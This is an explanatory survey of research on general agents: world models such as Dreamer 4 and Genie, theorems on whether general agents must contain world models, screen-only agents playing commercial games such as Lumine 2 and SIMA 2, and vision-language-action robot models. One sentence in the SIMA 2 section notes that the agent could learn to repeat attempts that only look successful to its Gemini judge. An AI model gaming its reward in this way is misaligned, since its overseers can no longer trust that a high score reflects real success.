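The model predicts only 16 steps ahead in a task that takes thousands, mainly because prediction errors compound. If it had a 1% chance of a serious mistake at each step, independently of the others, it would get through 16 steps without one 85% of the time, 100 steps 37% of the time, and 1,000 steps about once in 23,000 attempts. Real errors often compound faster than this, because each prediction is the input to the next, and one mistake can put the model in a situation unlike anything in its training data.

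Training can make the problem worse because an agent that maximises predicted reward learns to favour actions whose results the model overrates, much as the maximum in DQN selects overestimated values. If the agent can still play the real game, it will try those actions, get less reward than predicted, and collect data that corrects the model, but an agent that learns only from recordings cannot collect that data.

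DreamerV3 limits the effect of its model's errors by starting every imagined sequence from a state in real experience and using the critic to estimate the rewards after the sequence ends. The agent then relies partly on the critic, whose estimates can also be wrong. DreamerV3's successor aimed to build a model that stays accurate for longer.

### Dreamer 4 and recorded play

Dreamer 4 learned Minecraft without playing it during training. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained it on 2,541 hours of OpenAI recordings of contractors playing the game, including every mouse movement and key press.

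In the first phase of training, a large transformer learned to predict the next frame of video from earlier frames and the player's actions. In the second, it learned to imitate the players on 20 tasks, such as mining a log or crafting a furnace, and to predict when each task was complete. In the third, the researchers froze the world model and used RL to improve the policy on play simulated by the world model, with a penalty for straying far from the imitated behaviour.

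Two features of the model reduce compounding error. First, it predicts each clean frame directly. A common alternative predicts the change needed to turn noise into the frame, which tends to leave fine errors that build up. Second, the model adds slight noise to the earlier frames it works from, so that it learns to tolerate flaws in its own output. On a measure of how far 20-second generated videos differ from real ones, the finished model scored 57 and a version using the alternative method scored 124.

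The researchers tested the agent in 1,000 hour-long episodes. It started each one in a new world with no items, saw only the screen, and used an ordinary mouse and keyboard. The table gives the percentage of episodes in which it obtained each item, along with results for three agents that only imitated the players. One of these started from random weights, one from the vision-language model Gemma 3 and one from Dreamer 4's own world model.

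| Item | Imitation, random start | Imitation, from Gemma 3 | Imitation, from world model | Dreamer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 97.3 | 98.5 | 99.6 | 99.1 |
| Planks | 95.7 | 98.3 | 99.6 | 98.9 |
| Crafting table | 93.5 | 97.2 | 99.1 | 98.5 |
| Stick | 95.0 | 97.7 | 98.9 | 98.7 |
| Wooden pickaxe | 86.5 | 94.1 | 97.3 | 96.6 |
| Cobblestone | 83.9 | 91.6 | 97.2 | 95.9 |
| Stone pickaxe | 53.8 | 76.7 | 89.4 | 90.1 |
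| Iron ore | 26.5 | 46.3 | 62.9 | 66.7 |
| Furnace | 16.2 | 42.4 | 51.1 | 58.1 |
| Iron ingot | 4.3 | 22.5 | 27.8 | 39.5 |
| Iron pickaxe | 0.6 | 11.2 | 16.9 | 29.0 |
| Diamond | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |

Dreamer 4 was the first agent to get diamonds from recorded play alone, but it did so in only seven episodes. In the episodes where it got an iron pickaxe, it took about 13 minutes on average, which left most of the hour to search, but only about one in 40 of those episodes ended with a diamond. The researchers also gave the agent a fixed sequence of 25 subtasks, from mining logs to mining diamonds, so it did not have to work out the steps itself.

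The comparison suggests that the world model helped in two ways. Learning to predict video before imitating the players raised the success rate for iron pickaxes from 0.6% to 16.9%, though the agent that started from the world model had also seen more of the recordings. Practice in imagination then raised the rate to 29.0%, but it made almost no difference for the early items, which the agent had nearly mastered through imitation.

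Hafner and colleagues also had a person attempt 16 tasks inside several Minecraft models, such as building a wall or riding a boat. The person completed 14 in Dreamer 4's model and 5 in the best earlier one, which tended to fill in large structures that the player had not built. Dreamer 4's model still retains only 9.6 seconds of play, and items in the inventory sometimes change for no reason. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview that has since been updated, the new model trades speed for accuracy, generating experience more slowly than earlier Dreamer models.

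Another experiment is more relevant to generality. Recordings that include a player's key presses are much scarcer than ordinary video. When the researchers supplied the actions for only 100 of the 2,541 hours of video, the model learned the effects of actions nearly as well as with all of them. They then supplied actions only for the Overworld, the game's ordinary landscape, and tested the model in the Nether and the End, two regions with different scenery and materials. The model gained about 76–80% of the benefit of having actions for every region. But it had seen videos of those regions, and an earlier model trained without such videos predicted the Nether poorly. So knowledge of what actions do carried over to new places much better than knowledge of what the places were like.

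### Playable worlds from Genie 3 and Genie 4

A model of Minecraft can only provide practice in Minecraft. Google DeepMind's Genie models generate many different worlds on request, which a person can explore in real time. According to the abstract of *Keynote #9 Genie 3*, a talk at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, Genie 3 produces 24 frames a second and stays consistent for minutes. It simulates water, lighting and natural ecosystems, and users can change the world by typing. Google DeepMind previewed it in August 2025 and opened it to some US subscribers in January 2026 (Rivas, Breece and Chambers, 2026, *Project Genie*).

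Genie 4 followed on 28 October 2026. *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move* (Gangwar, 2026) describes it as Google's first real-time world model to generate its own sound. Genie 4 starts from a text description or an image and simulates colliding objects, flowing water, and people who move and speak. Google's Gemini models interpret the user's prompts and help keep events coherent.

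Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* page lists several limitations. Visual details drift and objects do not always persist, especially in longer sessions, after several complex prompts, or when the user moves around. The model has trouble with interactions between several independent agents. It cannot reproduce real places exactly, its sound is sometimes inaccurate, and text is often legible only if the prompt supplied it. A session lasts around a minute, which is shorter than the "minutes" claimed for Genie 3, although the two figures may not measure the same thing.

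The keynote abstract presents Genie 3 as a way to train agents on an unlimited range of environments, but published results fall far short of this. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that DeepMind was testing SIMA, an agent that follows instructions in three-dimensional worlds, inside Genie 3. Its successor, SIMA 2, has also acted in generated worlds. These tests do not show that training in a generated world would make an agent better elsewhere. The Genie 4 page lists agent training among future applications and gives no result for an agent trained in Genie 4 and tested elsewhere. In its robotics example, a Gemini model writes a plan and Genie 4 renders a robot carrying it out, but the page does not measure whether a real robot improves.

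Inaccuracy about the effects of actions is probably a bigger obstacle than the one-minute limit, since DreamerV3 learned from imagined sequences of 16 steps. Hafner and colleagues wrote in the Dreamer 4 paper that models like Genie 3 still struggled with the precise physics of objects, and that Genie 3 accepted only camera movements and one general "interact" button. Genie 4 may have improved on this, but realistic pictures are weak evidence that it has. Training also needs a reward, and The Decoder notes that Genie 3's simulation has no information about the agent's goal, so something else has to judge whether the agent succeeded.

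### Does a general agent need a world model?

These systems show that a world model can help, but an agent might become general without one. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour does not require an internal copy. The good-regulator theorem of 1970 seemed to imply the opposite, that anything that controls a system well must be a model of it. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out that the theorem counts even a policy that always takes the same action as a "model", and they prove a more meaningful version.

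Their theorem concerns an agent that can pursue many goals in one environment. A goal is a sequence of up to $n$ subgoals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between such sequences. The agent must succeed nearly as often as the best possible policy, for every goal $\psi$ of this kind:

$$P(\text{agent achieves } \psi) \;\geq\; (1-\delta)\,\max_\pi P(\pi \text{ achieves } \psi)$$

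Here $\delta$ is the agent's failure rate relative to the best policy. The environment must have finitely many states, at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities, and the agent must be able to reach any state from any other. The agent sees the full state, and its policy is deterministic, so it always makes the same choice in the same circumstances.

The proof recovers the environment's probabilities by offering the agent bets. Suppose a robot's door button works 70% of the time, and the robot does not have to be told this. Its goal is to press the button ten times and either get at most $k$ successes or get more than $k$, and its first move commits it to one option. With $k = 6$, the better bet is "more than 6", which wins 65% of the time. With $k = 7$, it is "at most 7", which wins 62% of the time. A robot that always bets well will switch between 6 and 7, so an observer can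 infer that the button works roughly two times in three. More presses give a finer estimate, and the same method works for every action in every state. If $p$ is the true probability of some result of an action and $\hat p$ is the recovered estimate, then:

$$|\hat p - p| \;\leq\; \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For the button and an agent with a 10% failure rate, the error is at most 0.23 when $n$ is 10 and 0.02 when $n$ is 1,000. Even an agent with a high failure rate must contain an accurate model if it can handle long enough goals. The model can still be quite wrong about rare events. If an event has a probability of one in a thousand, the error at $n = 1{,}000$ can be larger than the probability itself.

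Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that pursues only one-step goals need not contain a model of its world, because it has to know which action is most likely to work but not the probability that it will.

They conclude that there is no "model-free path" to general agents, and that this removes a key reason to avoid building explicit models. The theorem gives only limited support for the second conclusion. It shows that the information is present in a capable agent's behaviour, however the agent was built, so an agent trained without an explicit world model could acquire it too. The proof doesn't show that the agent uses this information to plan. The theorem also shows only that competence implies a model, so an agent can have a good model and still choose badly.

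*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that act partly at random and to environments that the agent sees only in part. When agents act partly at random, the proof requires a failure rate below one half. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) studies agents that have to infer a hidden situation from their own experience, so any knowledge of the world must be in their memory.

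### What partly competent agents must know

The hardest assumption to meet is competence at every goal up to a given depth, because real agents fail at some goals. Richens and colleagues tested such agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed some goals completely, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to them, but the method still recovered a fairly accurate model when their average performance was good. This result is encouraging, although it comes from a very small environment.

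Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, argue that uneven ability is unavoidable. They prove that any suboptimal policy that chooses actions from the current state alone will exceed any fixed failure rate below 100% on some sufficiently long goal, because small shortfalls multiply. If an agent is 1% worse than the best policy at some subgoal, and a goal requires that subgoal 500 times in a row, the agent's chance of success is less than 1% of the best policy's. No imperfect agent of this kind can therefore meet the original theorem's condition at every goal length, though this does not contradict the theorem, which fixes the length in advance.

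An agent can therefore succeed at its usual tasks even if its model is completely wrong about everything those tasks do not depend on. Lu and colleagues replace the single guarantee with separate ones for individual transitions, such as whether pressing a button opens a door. If an agent does well on goals that isolate one transition, its behaviour must accurately reflect that transition's probability. However, their procedure checks the estimated probability against the true one, so a tester must already know the true probability. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026) similarly concludes that agents competent at a limited set of intended outcomes need only a partial model covering the actions involved.

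This fits what Blüml and colleagues found when they tested Atari agents. An agent trained only to win at Pong has one goal in one fixed game, so the theorem does not imply that it must know how the ball would move if the opponent stood still. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* deals with cases where an agent plays well even though the explicit world model it is built on is poor.

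The theorem covers new goals in a world whose rules stay the same, but not new environments. Suppose a warning light and a pump always switch on together. An agent can meet every goal in that world without knowing which one controls the other, but it needs to know if someone disconnects the light. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to changed environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one, and general competence includes both.

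## Can agents that see only the screen play modern commercial games?

An agent called Lumine 2 finished the main story of the role-playing game Cyberpunk 2077 in 23.7 hours, using only the picture on the screen, a keyboard and a mouse. The story requires driving, fighting, using menus and following long conversations, and the game shows no running score that could serve as a reward. Tan, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Lumine 2*, say that to their knowledge it is the first agent to complete the whole main story of a modern big-budget game. Several similar agents can play parts of many commercial games. They learned mainly from recordings of people playing, with little or no RL.

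### A shared recipe

Most of these agents start as a vision-language model, which can already read a mission description and has probably learned that a locked door may need a key. Developers then train it on hundreds or thousands of hours of recorded play to predict the player's next action from the screen. Software turns the model's output into key presses and mouse movements.

Using the same controls as people lets one network learn from very different games. *Game-TARS* (ByteDance Seed, 2025) describes an agent whose physical actions are all combinations of mouse movements, clicks and key presses. With less than 10 billion tokens of training data, these controls worked no better in Minecraft than higher-level commands such as dragging from one point to another, but they allow recordings from any game or desktop program to go into the same training set. The finished agent trained on more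 than 500 billion tokens, including over 20,000 hours of play.

Google DeepMind (2024) introduced SIMA, an agent that followed short instructions such as "Go to the campfire" in a range of commercial games. The SIMA Team (2025), in *SIMA 2*, rebuilt it around Google's Gemini model so that it could also plan, talk to the user and handle more complicated requests. ByteDance Seed (2025), in *Lumine*, trained the predecessor of Lumine 2 on a single game. Magne, Awadalla and colleagues (2026), in *NitroGen*, left out the language model and used a far larger collection of videos. TechNode's *MiHoYo team open-sources GameScaling models that control games through keyboard and mouse* (2026) reports on a family of models from a team that includes researchers at miHoYo, the game company behind Genshin Impact.

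| Agent | Starting point | Recorded play | Part played by RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIMA 2 | Gemini Flash-Lite | Mostly human play, from seven commercial games and three research environments | Learns from rewards given by Gemini in tests of self-improvement |
| Game-TARS | A vision-language model | Over 20,000 hours | Limited; some later training selects among the model's own outputs |
| NitroGen | A network trained to recognise images | 40,000 hours from over 1,000 games | None |
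| Lumine | Qwen2-VL-7B | 1,731 hours from one game, plus smaller labelled sets | None in its three training stages |
| Lumine 2 | Qwen3.5-9B | Over 10,000 hours from 134 games | The paper's abstract mentions none |

The selection step in Game-TARS is called rejection fine-tuning. A model produces several outputs, its developers discard the poor ones, and the model learns to imitate the rest. ByteDance Seed used this method to teach the agent when to stop and reason. The model learns from its own behaviour, but the process is closer to selective imitation than to the long trial and error of DQN.

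Commercial games are awkward for training RL agents. They rarely come with a simulator that can run many fast copies, and training programs usually can't access their internal state. Many also lack a clear reward. Agent57 needed years of play to master some Atari games, and that much practice would be impractical in a game that runs only at normal speed.

### Learning from recordings

Ordinary gameplay videos do not show which buttons the player pressed, and paying people to record their inputs is expensive. Magne and colleagues found a cheaper source in videos that show a small picture of the player's gamepad in a corner of the screen, with the pressed buttons lit up. Displaying the gamepad this way began mainly among speedrunners, who compete to finish games quickly.

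The researchers collected 71,000 hours of these videos and trained a network to read the buttons and joysticks. In recordings where they knew the true inputs, the network read the buttons with an average accuracy of 96% but was less precise with the joysticks. They kept only the 40,000 hours from stretches where the player was active at least half the time, because the agent otherwise learned to do nothing too often. They also covered up the gamepad picture, since an agent could have predicted the buttons from it without learning anything about the game.

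The collection is less varied than its thousand games suggest. Fifteen games have more than 1,000 hours of video each, so they supply over 15,000 of the 40,000 hours. Action role-playing games account for more than a third of the total.

Small timing errors can also ruin recorded play as training data. In ByteDance Seed's recordings for Game-TARS, software delays made each action appear slightly after the picture it belonged to. An agent trained on such data can see that the view has started to turn and infer that the player moved the mouse, but this doesn't help it decide whether to turn. ByteDance Seed used the cursor's movements on the screen to match each action with the right picture.

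Repeated actions cause a different problem. In these recordings, over 90% of actions are the same as the one before, as when a player holds down a key to keep walking. An agent that always repeated its last action would predict most of the data correctly, yet it would never start, turn or stop. Game-TARS therefore gives less weight to repetitions:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_t \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{k_t-1} \log P(a_t \mid \text{history})$$

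Here $a_t$ is the player's action at step $t$, and $k_t$ is the number of steps in a row for which the player has taken it. If the player walks forwards for 20 steps, the first step has a weight of 1, the second ½, the third ¼, and so on, for a total of about 2. The first step therefore makes up about half of the total weight. With equal weights, it would make up a twentieth.

Recordings of actions also leave out the player's reasons. ByteDance Seed asked players to think aloud at least three times a minute, transcribed their speech and matched each thought with the action it led to. Game-TARS learned from this data to write out its reasoning at important moments and otherwise to act without doing so.

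### Lumine and the problem of real time

Commercial games keep running while an agent chooses its next move. Julian Togelius, a researcher at New York University, called playing in real time from visual input alone "hard mode" in *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3*. NitroGen avoids this difficulty because its test software stops the game's clock while the network chooses its next moves. Lumine and Lumine 2 play at normal speed.

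Lumine trained on Genshin Impact, an open-world role-playing game with hundreds of hours of content. It first learned basic control from 1,731 hours of human play. It learned to interact with objects, then to fight and use menus, and later to navigate and use the game's special mechanisms. It then trained on another 200 hours of play paired with written instructions, after which it succeeded at more than 80% of a range of tasks that took from ten seconds to several minutes. The last 15 hours contained written reasoning and taught it to reason in writing when it needed to.

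Lumine receives five screenshots a second and responds to each with six actions. It usually acts without writing out its reasoning first, which keeps the delay short. ByteDance Seed also made the model's calculations about 25 times faster overall. Lumine's memory holds up to 20 recent steps, or about four seconds of play, along with its earlier reasoning.

Lumine completed the first act of the game's opening story, about an hour of play, as efficiently as expert players. It did comparably well on the next two acts, which take people about four hours. It had already trained on examples of people completing those two acts, which were in its 1,731 hours of gameplay data but not in its 15 hours of reasoning data.

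### Two kinds of memory in Lumine 2

Lumine 2 applies the same approach to 134 games and adds a longer memory. According to Local Model Watch's *「Lumine2-GGUF」ゲーム操作特化型視覚言語モデル* (2026), which summarises the model's documentation, the agent receives a picture every 200 milliseconds and answers with one keyboard or mouse command. It also receives a written prompt for each game and an instruction for the task.

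Lumine 2's short-term memory holds up to 120 pictures, covering the last 24 seconds, and its longer memory holds up to 15 earlier episodes of reasoning, covering several minutes. Tan, Zou and colleagues call their way of maintaining the two a "Sliding-And-Sawtooth Hybrid", which suggests a mixture of two standard methods. A sliding memory drops its oldest item whenever a new one arrives, while a sawtooth memory fills up and then drops many items at once. Dropping items in batches can save time because a language model can reuse its earlier calculations as long as the beginning of its input stays the same. Lumine 2 takes 136 milliseconds per step on average when everything, including the game, runs on one consumer graphics card.

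Suppose a character in the game tells the agent the code for a door. After 24 seconds, the agent no longer has any picture of the conversation. If it wrote the code in its reasoning, the code remains available until 15 newer episodes have replaced the one containing it, which takes five minutes at one episode every 20 seconds. After that, the agent can use the code only if it is still on the screen or in a menu, or if a later thought repeated it.

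Lumine 2 can remember only five minutes of play, and the main story of Cyberpunk 2077 took it more than 280 times as long. It can probably finish the story with such a short memory because the game saves the player's progress, lists the current objective and marks the destination on a map, so for most of the story the agent only needs to work out what to do next.

This fits the failures that Tan, Zou and colleagues describe. They conclude that low-level control, such as aiming and steering, is no longer the main bottleneck. Recurring failures point to memory and to in-context learning, which means improving at a task from what has happened so far in it, without changing the network's weights. The two are closely connected, because if an enemy keeps defeating the agent with the same attack, the agent can learn to avoid it only while it still has some record of the earlier fights.

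### How good is a completed story as evidence?

Lumine 2 finished Cyberpunk 2077 in 23.7 hours. In *Open AI Agent Lumine 2 Beats Cyberpunk 2077 in 23.7 Hours*, Faisal (2026) compares this with an average of 27.3 hours for human players, taken from the website HowLongToBeat. The shorter time does not necessarily mean better play, because many people stop to explore. Faisal also notes that the published material gives no success rates for individual games and no counts of retries. Players who die in Cyberpunk 2077 can usually load a recent save and try again, so the finishing time alone does not show whether Lumine 2 played smoothly or failed often and kept trying.

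Even so, finishing the story is a demanding test of reliability. An agent would have failed if it had got permanently stuck even once in nearly 24 hours, or if it could not drive or work out how to use an essential menu. By comparison, the longest story that Lumine completed takes people about five hours.

The same network can also play a wide variety of games. It finished Marvel's Spider-Man 2 in about 23 hours and took a World of Warcraft character to level 31 in 21 hours. It made hours of progress in other games, including Diablo IV, The Witcher 3 and Death Stranding 2. However, making progress is a much weaker result than finishing, and the number of hours played is, on its own, a poor measure of how well the agent played.

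Lumine 2 took 14.3 hours to finish the opening story of Genshin Impact, while Lumine finished it about as fast as people who take five hours. These times are hard to compare because Lumine 2 started with a new account, and the game makes new players gain levels before it unlocks some parts of the story. This may explain most of the difference, so the longer time is not good evidence that the newer agent plays worse.

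Cyberpunk 2077 was apparently one of the training games, since Tan, Zou and colleagues describe only its expansion as unseen. If they had divided the 10,000 hours evenly, each game would have had about 75 hours, enough to show the main story of Cyberpunk 2077 nearly three times. Finishing the game is therefore strong evidence that one network can carry out very long tasks it has trained on, but evidence about unfamiliar tasks has to come from other games.

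### Degrees of novelty

Game content can be unfamiliar to an agent to different degrees. A new mission may need only the skills of earlier missions in a different place. An expansion adds places, characters and missions but normally keeps the controls and most of the rules. An unseen game in a familiar genre has its own menus and rules, though they often follow the same conventions. A game in an unfamiliar genre may require the agent to pursue different goals or make different kinds of decisions. The table shows where the main results fall on this scale.

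| What was new | Agent and test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mission in a known game | Lumine in Liyue, a region of Genshin Impact absent from its training | Completed the first mission, about one hour long |
| Expansion of a known game | Lumine 2 in Cyberpunk 2077: Phantom Liberty | Completed the main story |
| Game of a familiar genre | Lumine in Wuthering Waves | Completed a 100-minute mission |
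| Game of a familiar genre | Lumine 2 in Phantom Blade Zero | Made hours of progress |
| Game of a familiar genre | SIMA 2 in ASKA | Performed better than SIMA 1 |
| Game of a familiar genre | NitroGen in two held-out games, after fine-tuning | Usually did better than a network trained from scratch |
| Game of a partly unfamiliar genre | Lumine in Honkai: Star Rail | Completed the first chapter, about five hours long |
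| Game of a partly unfamiliar genre | SIMA 2 in The Gunk | Tested informally, without success rates |

Lumine 2's performance in Phantom Liberty is good evidence that it does more than replay the routes in its recordings, because no recording contained the expansion's missions. It is weaker evidence that the agent can learn new rules, because driving, shooting, conversations and menus work much as they do in the main game. The expansion also came out in 2023, so the language model inside Lumine 2 may have been trained on guides to it.

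The SIMA Team chose two held-out games that differ in how much Gemini's training data is likely to include about them. Minecraft was absent from SIMA 2's gameplay training, but the internet is full of writing and pictures about it. The Minecraft test used 50 tasks, each from 15 starting points, and covered fighting, mining and crafting. ASKA, a game about building a Viking village, became publicly available only in June 2024. Gemini's training data probably included much less about it, although gathering wood, using tools and building are also common in SIMA 2's training games.

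The SIMA Team reports that SIMA 2 substantially narrowed the gap between SIMA 1 and people across its test games, and that it generalised well to unseen games. The team also tried it in realistic landscapes and cities that Genie 3 generated on request, so nobody could have recorded play in them beforehand. But these worlds offered few ways to interact, and the main challenge was unfamiliar scenery. As with The Gunk, the team judged the agent's behaviour without measuring a success rate.

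Lumine's most interesting result is on Honkai: Star Rail, because the game's fights are turn-based and Lumine had trained only on Genshin Impact, where they take place in real time. It still completed a five-hour chapter without fine-tuning. However, the two games come from the same company and have similar characters, menus and missions. Star Rail was also absent from Lumine 2's training data, but it was probably less of a departure for that agent, which had trained on 134 games.

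Game-TARS reports that its agent came close to the generality of first-time human players on unseen 3D web games. The agent also roughly doubled the success rate of the best earlier specialist in Minecraft, and beat GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet in tests based on first-person shooters. Those three language models date from 2025, and much stronger ones have since replaced them, but the comparison shows that training on recorded play can give an agent skills that general language models of the same period lacked.

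### What NitroGen's 52% means

NitroGen's results on unseen games are easy to misread, because the network trained on recordings of each game before it was tested. Magne and colleagues left one game out of the initial training data, then fine-tuned the network on recordings of that game. They compared it with a network of the same design that trained only on those recordings, with the same computing budget. They did this for two games, a 3D action role-playing game and a roguelike, which generates new levels for each attempt.

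The network with earlier training completed 10% more tasks on average across the different amounts of data. With 30 hours of recordings from the new game, it completed up to 52% more for one type of task. Both figures are relative, so a 52% improvement could mean a rise from 25% to 38% of tasks, or from 50% to 76%. A 10% improvement on a rate of 50% is only five percentage points. Because both networks had trained on the game, neither figure measures what NitroGen can do in a game it has never seen.

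Magne and colleagues also tested NitroGen without fine-tuning, on 30 tasks from ten games. The tasks included boss fights, reaching a particular place and using mechanics specific to one game. They describe the success rates as "non-trivial". NitroGen did about as well in games that generate new levels as in games with fixed ones, which suggests that it was not relying mainly on memorised layouts. But each game's rate comes from 15 attempts. If the true success rate is 50% and the attempts are independent, the standard error is about 13 percentage points, so the test could easily miss a moderate difference.

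NitroGen's design limits it to short tasks. It has 500 million weights, takes a single small picture of the screen as input and outputs the next 16 actions. It has no memory of earlier pictures and cannot take instructions. Magne and colleagues found no benefit from giving it more pictures, probably because the opening scene of their chosen tasks made clear what to do. A network like this can learn to dodge an enemy's attack, but it could not remember which of two identical corridors it had already searched.

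### Improvement from an agent's own play

SIMA 2 comes closest to using RL the way a person might practise a new game. After training SIMA 2 on recorded play, the SIMA Team placed it in a new environment without human demonstrations. One Gemini model proposed tasks, another watched and scored its attempts, and SIMA 2 then learned from this experience. According to the team, it acquired new skills this way and could also improve inside worlds generated by Genie 3.

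This method addresses two difficulties of using RL in commercial games, because developers do not have to write a list of tasks and the game does not have to provide a reward. The agent can also learn things that the recordings do not show. But the method depends on how well Gemini judges success from video. If Gemini gives a high score to an attempt that only looks successful, SIMA 2 will learn to repeat it.

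The process also takes extra training, whereas a person learns during the first hour of play. It may also cause forgetting. In the main training, the SIMA Team guarded against this by mixing Gemini's original training data with the recorded play, which they found crucial for preserving the model's ability to reason and hold a conversation. Lumine 2, by contrast, can play for a whole day, but it retains what it works out about a new game only for the few minutes its memory covers.

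## Can one model control robots across many physical tasks?

A single trained network can now fold laundry, make espresso and tidy kitchens it has never seen, using robots of different shapes. Its developers report success rates that often exceed 90% on tasks it trained on and are about 60–80% when the task, or the combination of task and robot, is new. Like the agents that play commercial games, such networks usually start as vision-language models and learn mostly by imitation. RL has so far been most useful for making robots faster and more reliable at familiar tasks.

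### From camera images to movements

A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes in camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. Gato controlled a robot arm in 2022, but Lee (2026), in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, dates the field's "GPT-3 moment" to July 2023, when Google announced RT-2. To build RT-2, Google trained a vision-language model to produce robot actions directly.

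A later example is π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence, which Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, tested on robots with two arms and a wheeled base. Told to clean a kitchen, the model first writes down a subtask, such as "pick up the plate", and then works out the movements for it:

$$\pi(a, \hat\ell \mid o, \ell) = \pi(a \mid o, \hat\ell)\;\pi(\hat\ell \mid o, \ell)$$

Here $o$ is the camera images and the positions of the robot's joints, $\ell$ is the instruction, $\hat\ell$ is the subtask and $a$ is the movements. The movements depend on the instruction only through the subtask, so the model can learn the two steps from different data. Pictures and text from the web help it choose a sensible subtask, and recordings of other robots help it carry one out.

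Each movement command for these robots is a list of 18 or 19 numbers for the arms, grippers, torso and base, and the robot receives 50 commands a second. Running a large network for every command would be too slow, so the model produces commands in batches called action chunks. The model's successor, π0.7, generates 50 commands at a time. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25, and then π0.7 generates a new chunk from new images. On most of its robots, this happens every 0.3 or 0.5 seconds.

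The model also has to cope with demonstrations that disagree. If half the demonstrators grasp a mug from the left and half from the right, a network that predicts the average will reach for the middle. Black and colleagues avoid this with flow matching, which mixes a recorded movement $a$ with random noise $\omega$:

$$x_\tau = \tau a + (1-\tau)\,\omega$$

The network receives the mixture, for values of $\tau$ between 0 and 1, and learns to predict the difference between the noise and the movement. Suppose the recorded setting for a joint is 0.4 and the noise is −0.6. At the halfway point, −0.1, the network should learn that the recorded setting lies in the positive direction. To control the robot, the model starts from pure noise and takes ten small steps in the directions it predicts. Different starting noise can lead to a grasp from the left or from the right, but seldom to one in between.

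### Why developers pool data from different robots

Recording robots takes a lot of time and labor. For *D2E*, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2025) used 14 annotators to collect 335 hours of people playing computer games in one month. DROID, a robot dataset of similar size, took 50 people at 13 institutions a year. The *D2E* network, first trained on game recordings, later succeeded in 96.6% of trials on LIBERO, a standard set of simulated robot-arm tasks. But simulation leaves out many of the difficulties of handling real objects.

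Most developers get more robot data by combining recordings from many machines. Black and colleagues had about 400 hours of recordings of their mobile robots doing housework in about 100 homes. They added recordings from table-mounted arms, which were light enough to carry into many more homes, and from various robots doing other tasks in laboratories. In the first phase of training, 97.6% of the examples came from sources other than mobile robots doing housework. To put every robot's data in one format, they rescaled each movement to a common range and, for robots with fewer joints, filled the unused places with zeros.

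Removing either the fixed-arm data or the laboratory data made the model significantly worse at tidying. Removing the web data did not significantly affect tidying, but it made the model much worse at following instructions about unfamiliar kinds of object. The model therefore seems to learn skills from other robots' data and the names and appearances of things from web data.

### Unfamiliar homes

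Black and colleagues tested robots controlled by the model π0.5 in the kitchens and bedrooms of three real homes that were not in its training data. The robots put items in a drawer, dishes in the sink and clothes in a laundry basket. Many of the tasks took two to five minutes, and the results are averages of ten trials for each task and setting. The researchers report consistent success, measured by the share of steps completed, so putting away half the dishes counts as about 50%. The objects were also new to the model, but its training had covered the robots and the kinds of task.

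In tests in mock homes, the researchers also varied the number of places in the mobile-robot training data from 3 to 104, while keeping the number of distinct training examples the same. Performance generally improved with more places. With 104, the model tidied about as well as a version trained on data from the test homes. This result depended on the pooled data, because without it even a model trained on the test homes did significantly worse.

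### New tasks and new combinations

Ai, Amin and colleagues, in *π0.7*, tested a later model from the same company on several kinds of novelty.

| What was new | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rooms | 14 sequences of three to six instructions, in four kitchens and two bedrooms | Followed far more instructions correctly than π0.5 and π0.6 |
| Pairing of task and robot | Folding a T-shirt with two large industrial arms | 80% success |
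| Short task | Scooping rice into a cooker, wiping headphones, spinning a desk fan | Often succeeded without further training |
| Long task | Loading an air fryer, toasting a bagel | Needed step-by-step coaching at first |

The most striking test was folding T-shirts. The model was trained on recordings of other robots folding laundry and of these arms doing other tasks, but not of these arms folding anything. The researchers compared it with ten of their most experienced operators, who controlled the same arms remotely and had never used them to fold a shirt. The operators made three attempts each and succeeded 80.6% of the time. With only 30 attempts, the margin of error is roughly 14 percentage points, so the model's and operators' true success rates could differ noticeably. The operators also had no warm-up, and the arms are awkward to control remotely. The result shows that the model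 can transfer a skill to new arms about as well as an expert operator can, but not that it folds shirts as well as a person does by hand.

π0.7 used a second model for its best result on this test. An image generator draws what the cameras should see a few seconds later, such as a sleeve folded inwards, and π0.7 works towards the picture. This is a modest use of a world model, with no search through possible futures and no practice in imagination.

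Long tasks show the limits of π0.7's generality. It could not cook a sweet potato in an air fryer when simply asked to. A person had to talk it through the task, with instructions such as "open the air fryer". The researchers then trained another part of the system on those instructions, and the robot did the task alone about as well as it had with coaching. Teaching a robot this way takes less work than demonstrating the movements, but a person still had to supply the plan.

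Ai and colleagues put success on unfamiliar tasks and pairings at 60–80%. They admit that they can't be sure which tasks are unfamiliar, because the training data is so large that related behaviour may appear in it under another label. They argue that generalisation consists of recombining old skills anyway. That is a fair reply for a user who just wants a task done, but the 60–80% figure probably overstates success on tasks with no close relatives in the data.

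### Gemini Robotics

Google DeepMind (2025) reported in September 2025 that its model could perform tasks on a humanoid and on a pair of Franka arms even when training had shown those tasks only on the two-armed ALOHA 2 robot. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduced a vision-language-action model that controls an entire humanoid. Asked to put a watering can in a bin on a low shelf, the robot walks to a table, picks up the can, and carries it to the bin. A separate Gemini model plans longer jobs and checks progress. A smaller version of the vision-language-action model can adapt to an unfamiliar two-armed robot with a few hours of data, typically fewer than 200 examples.

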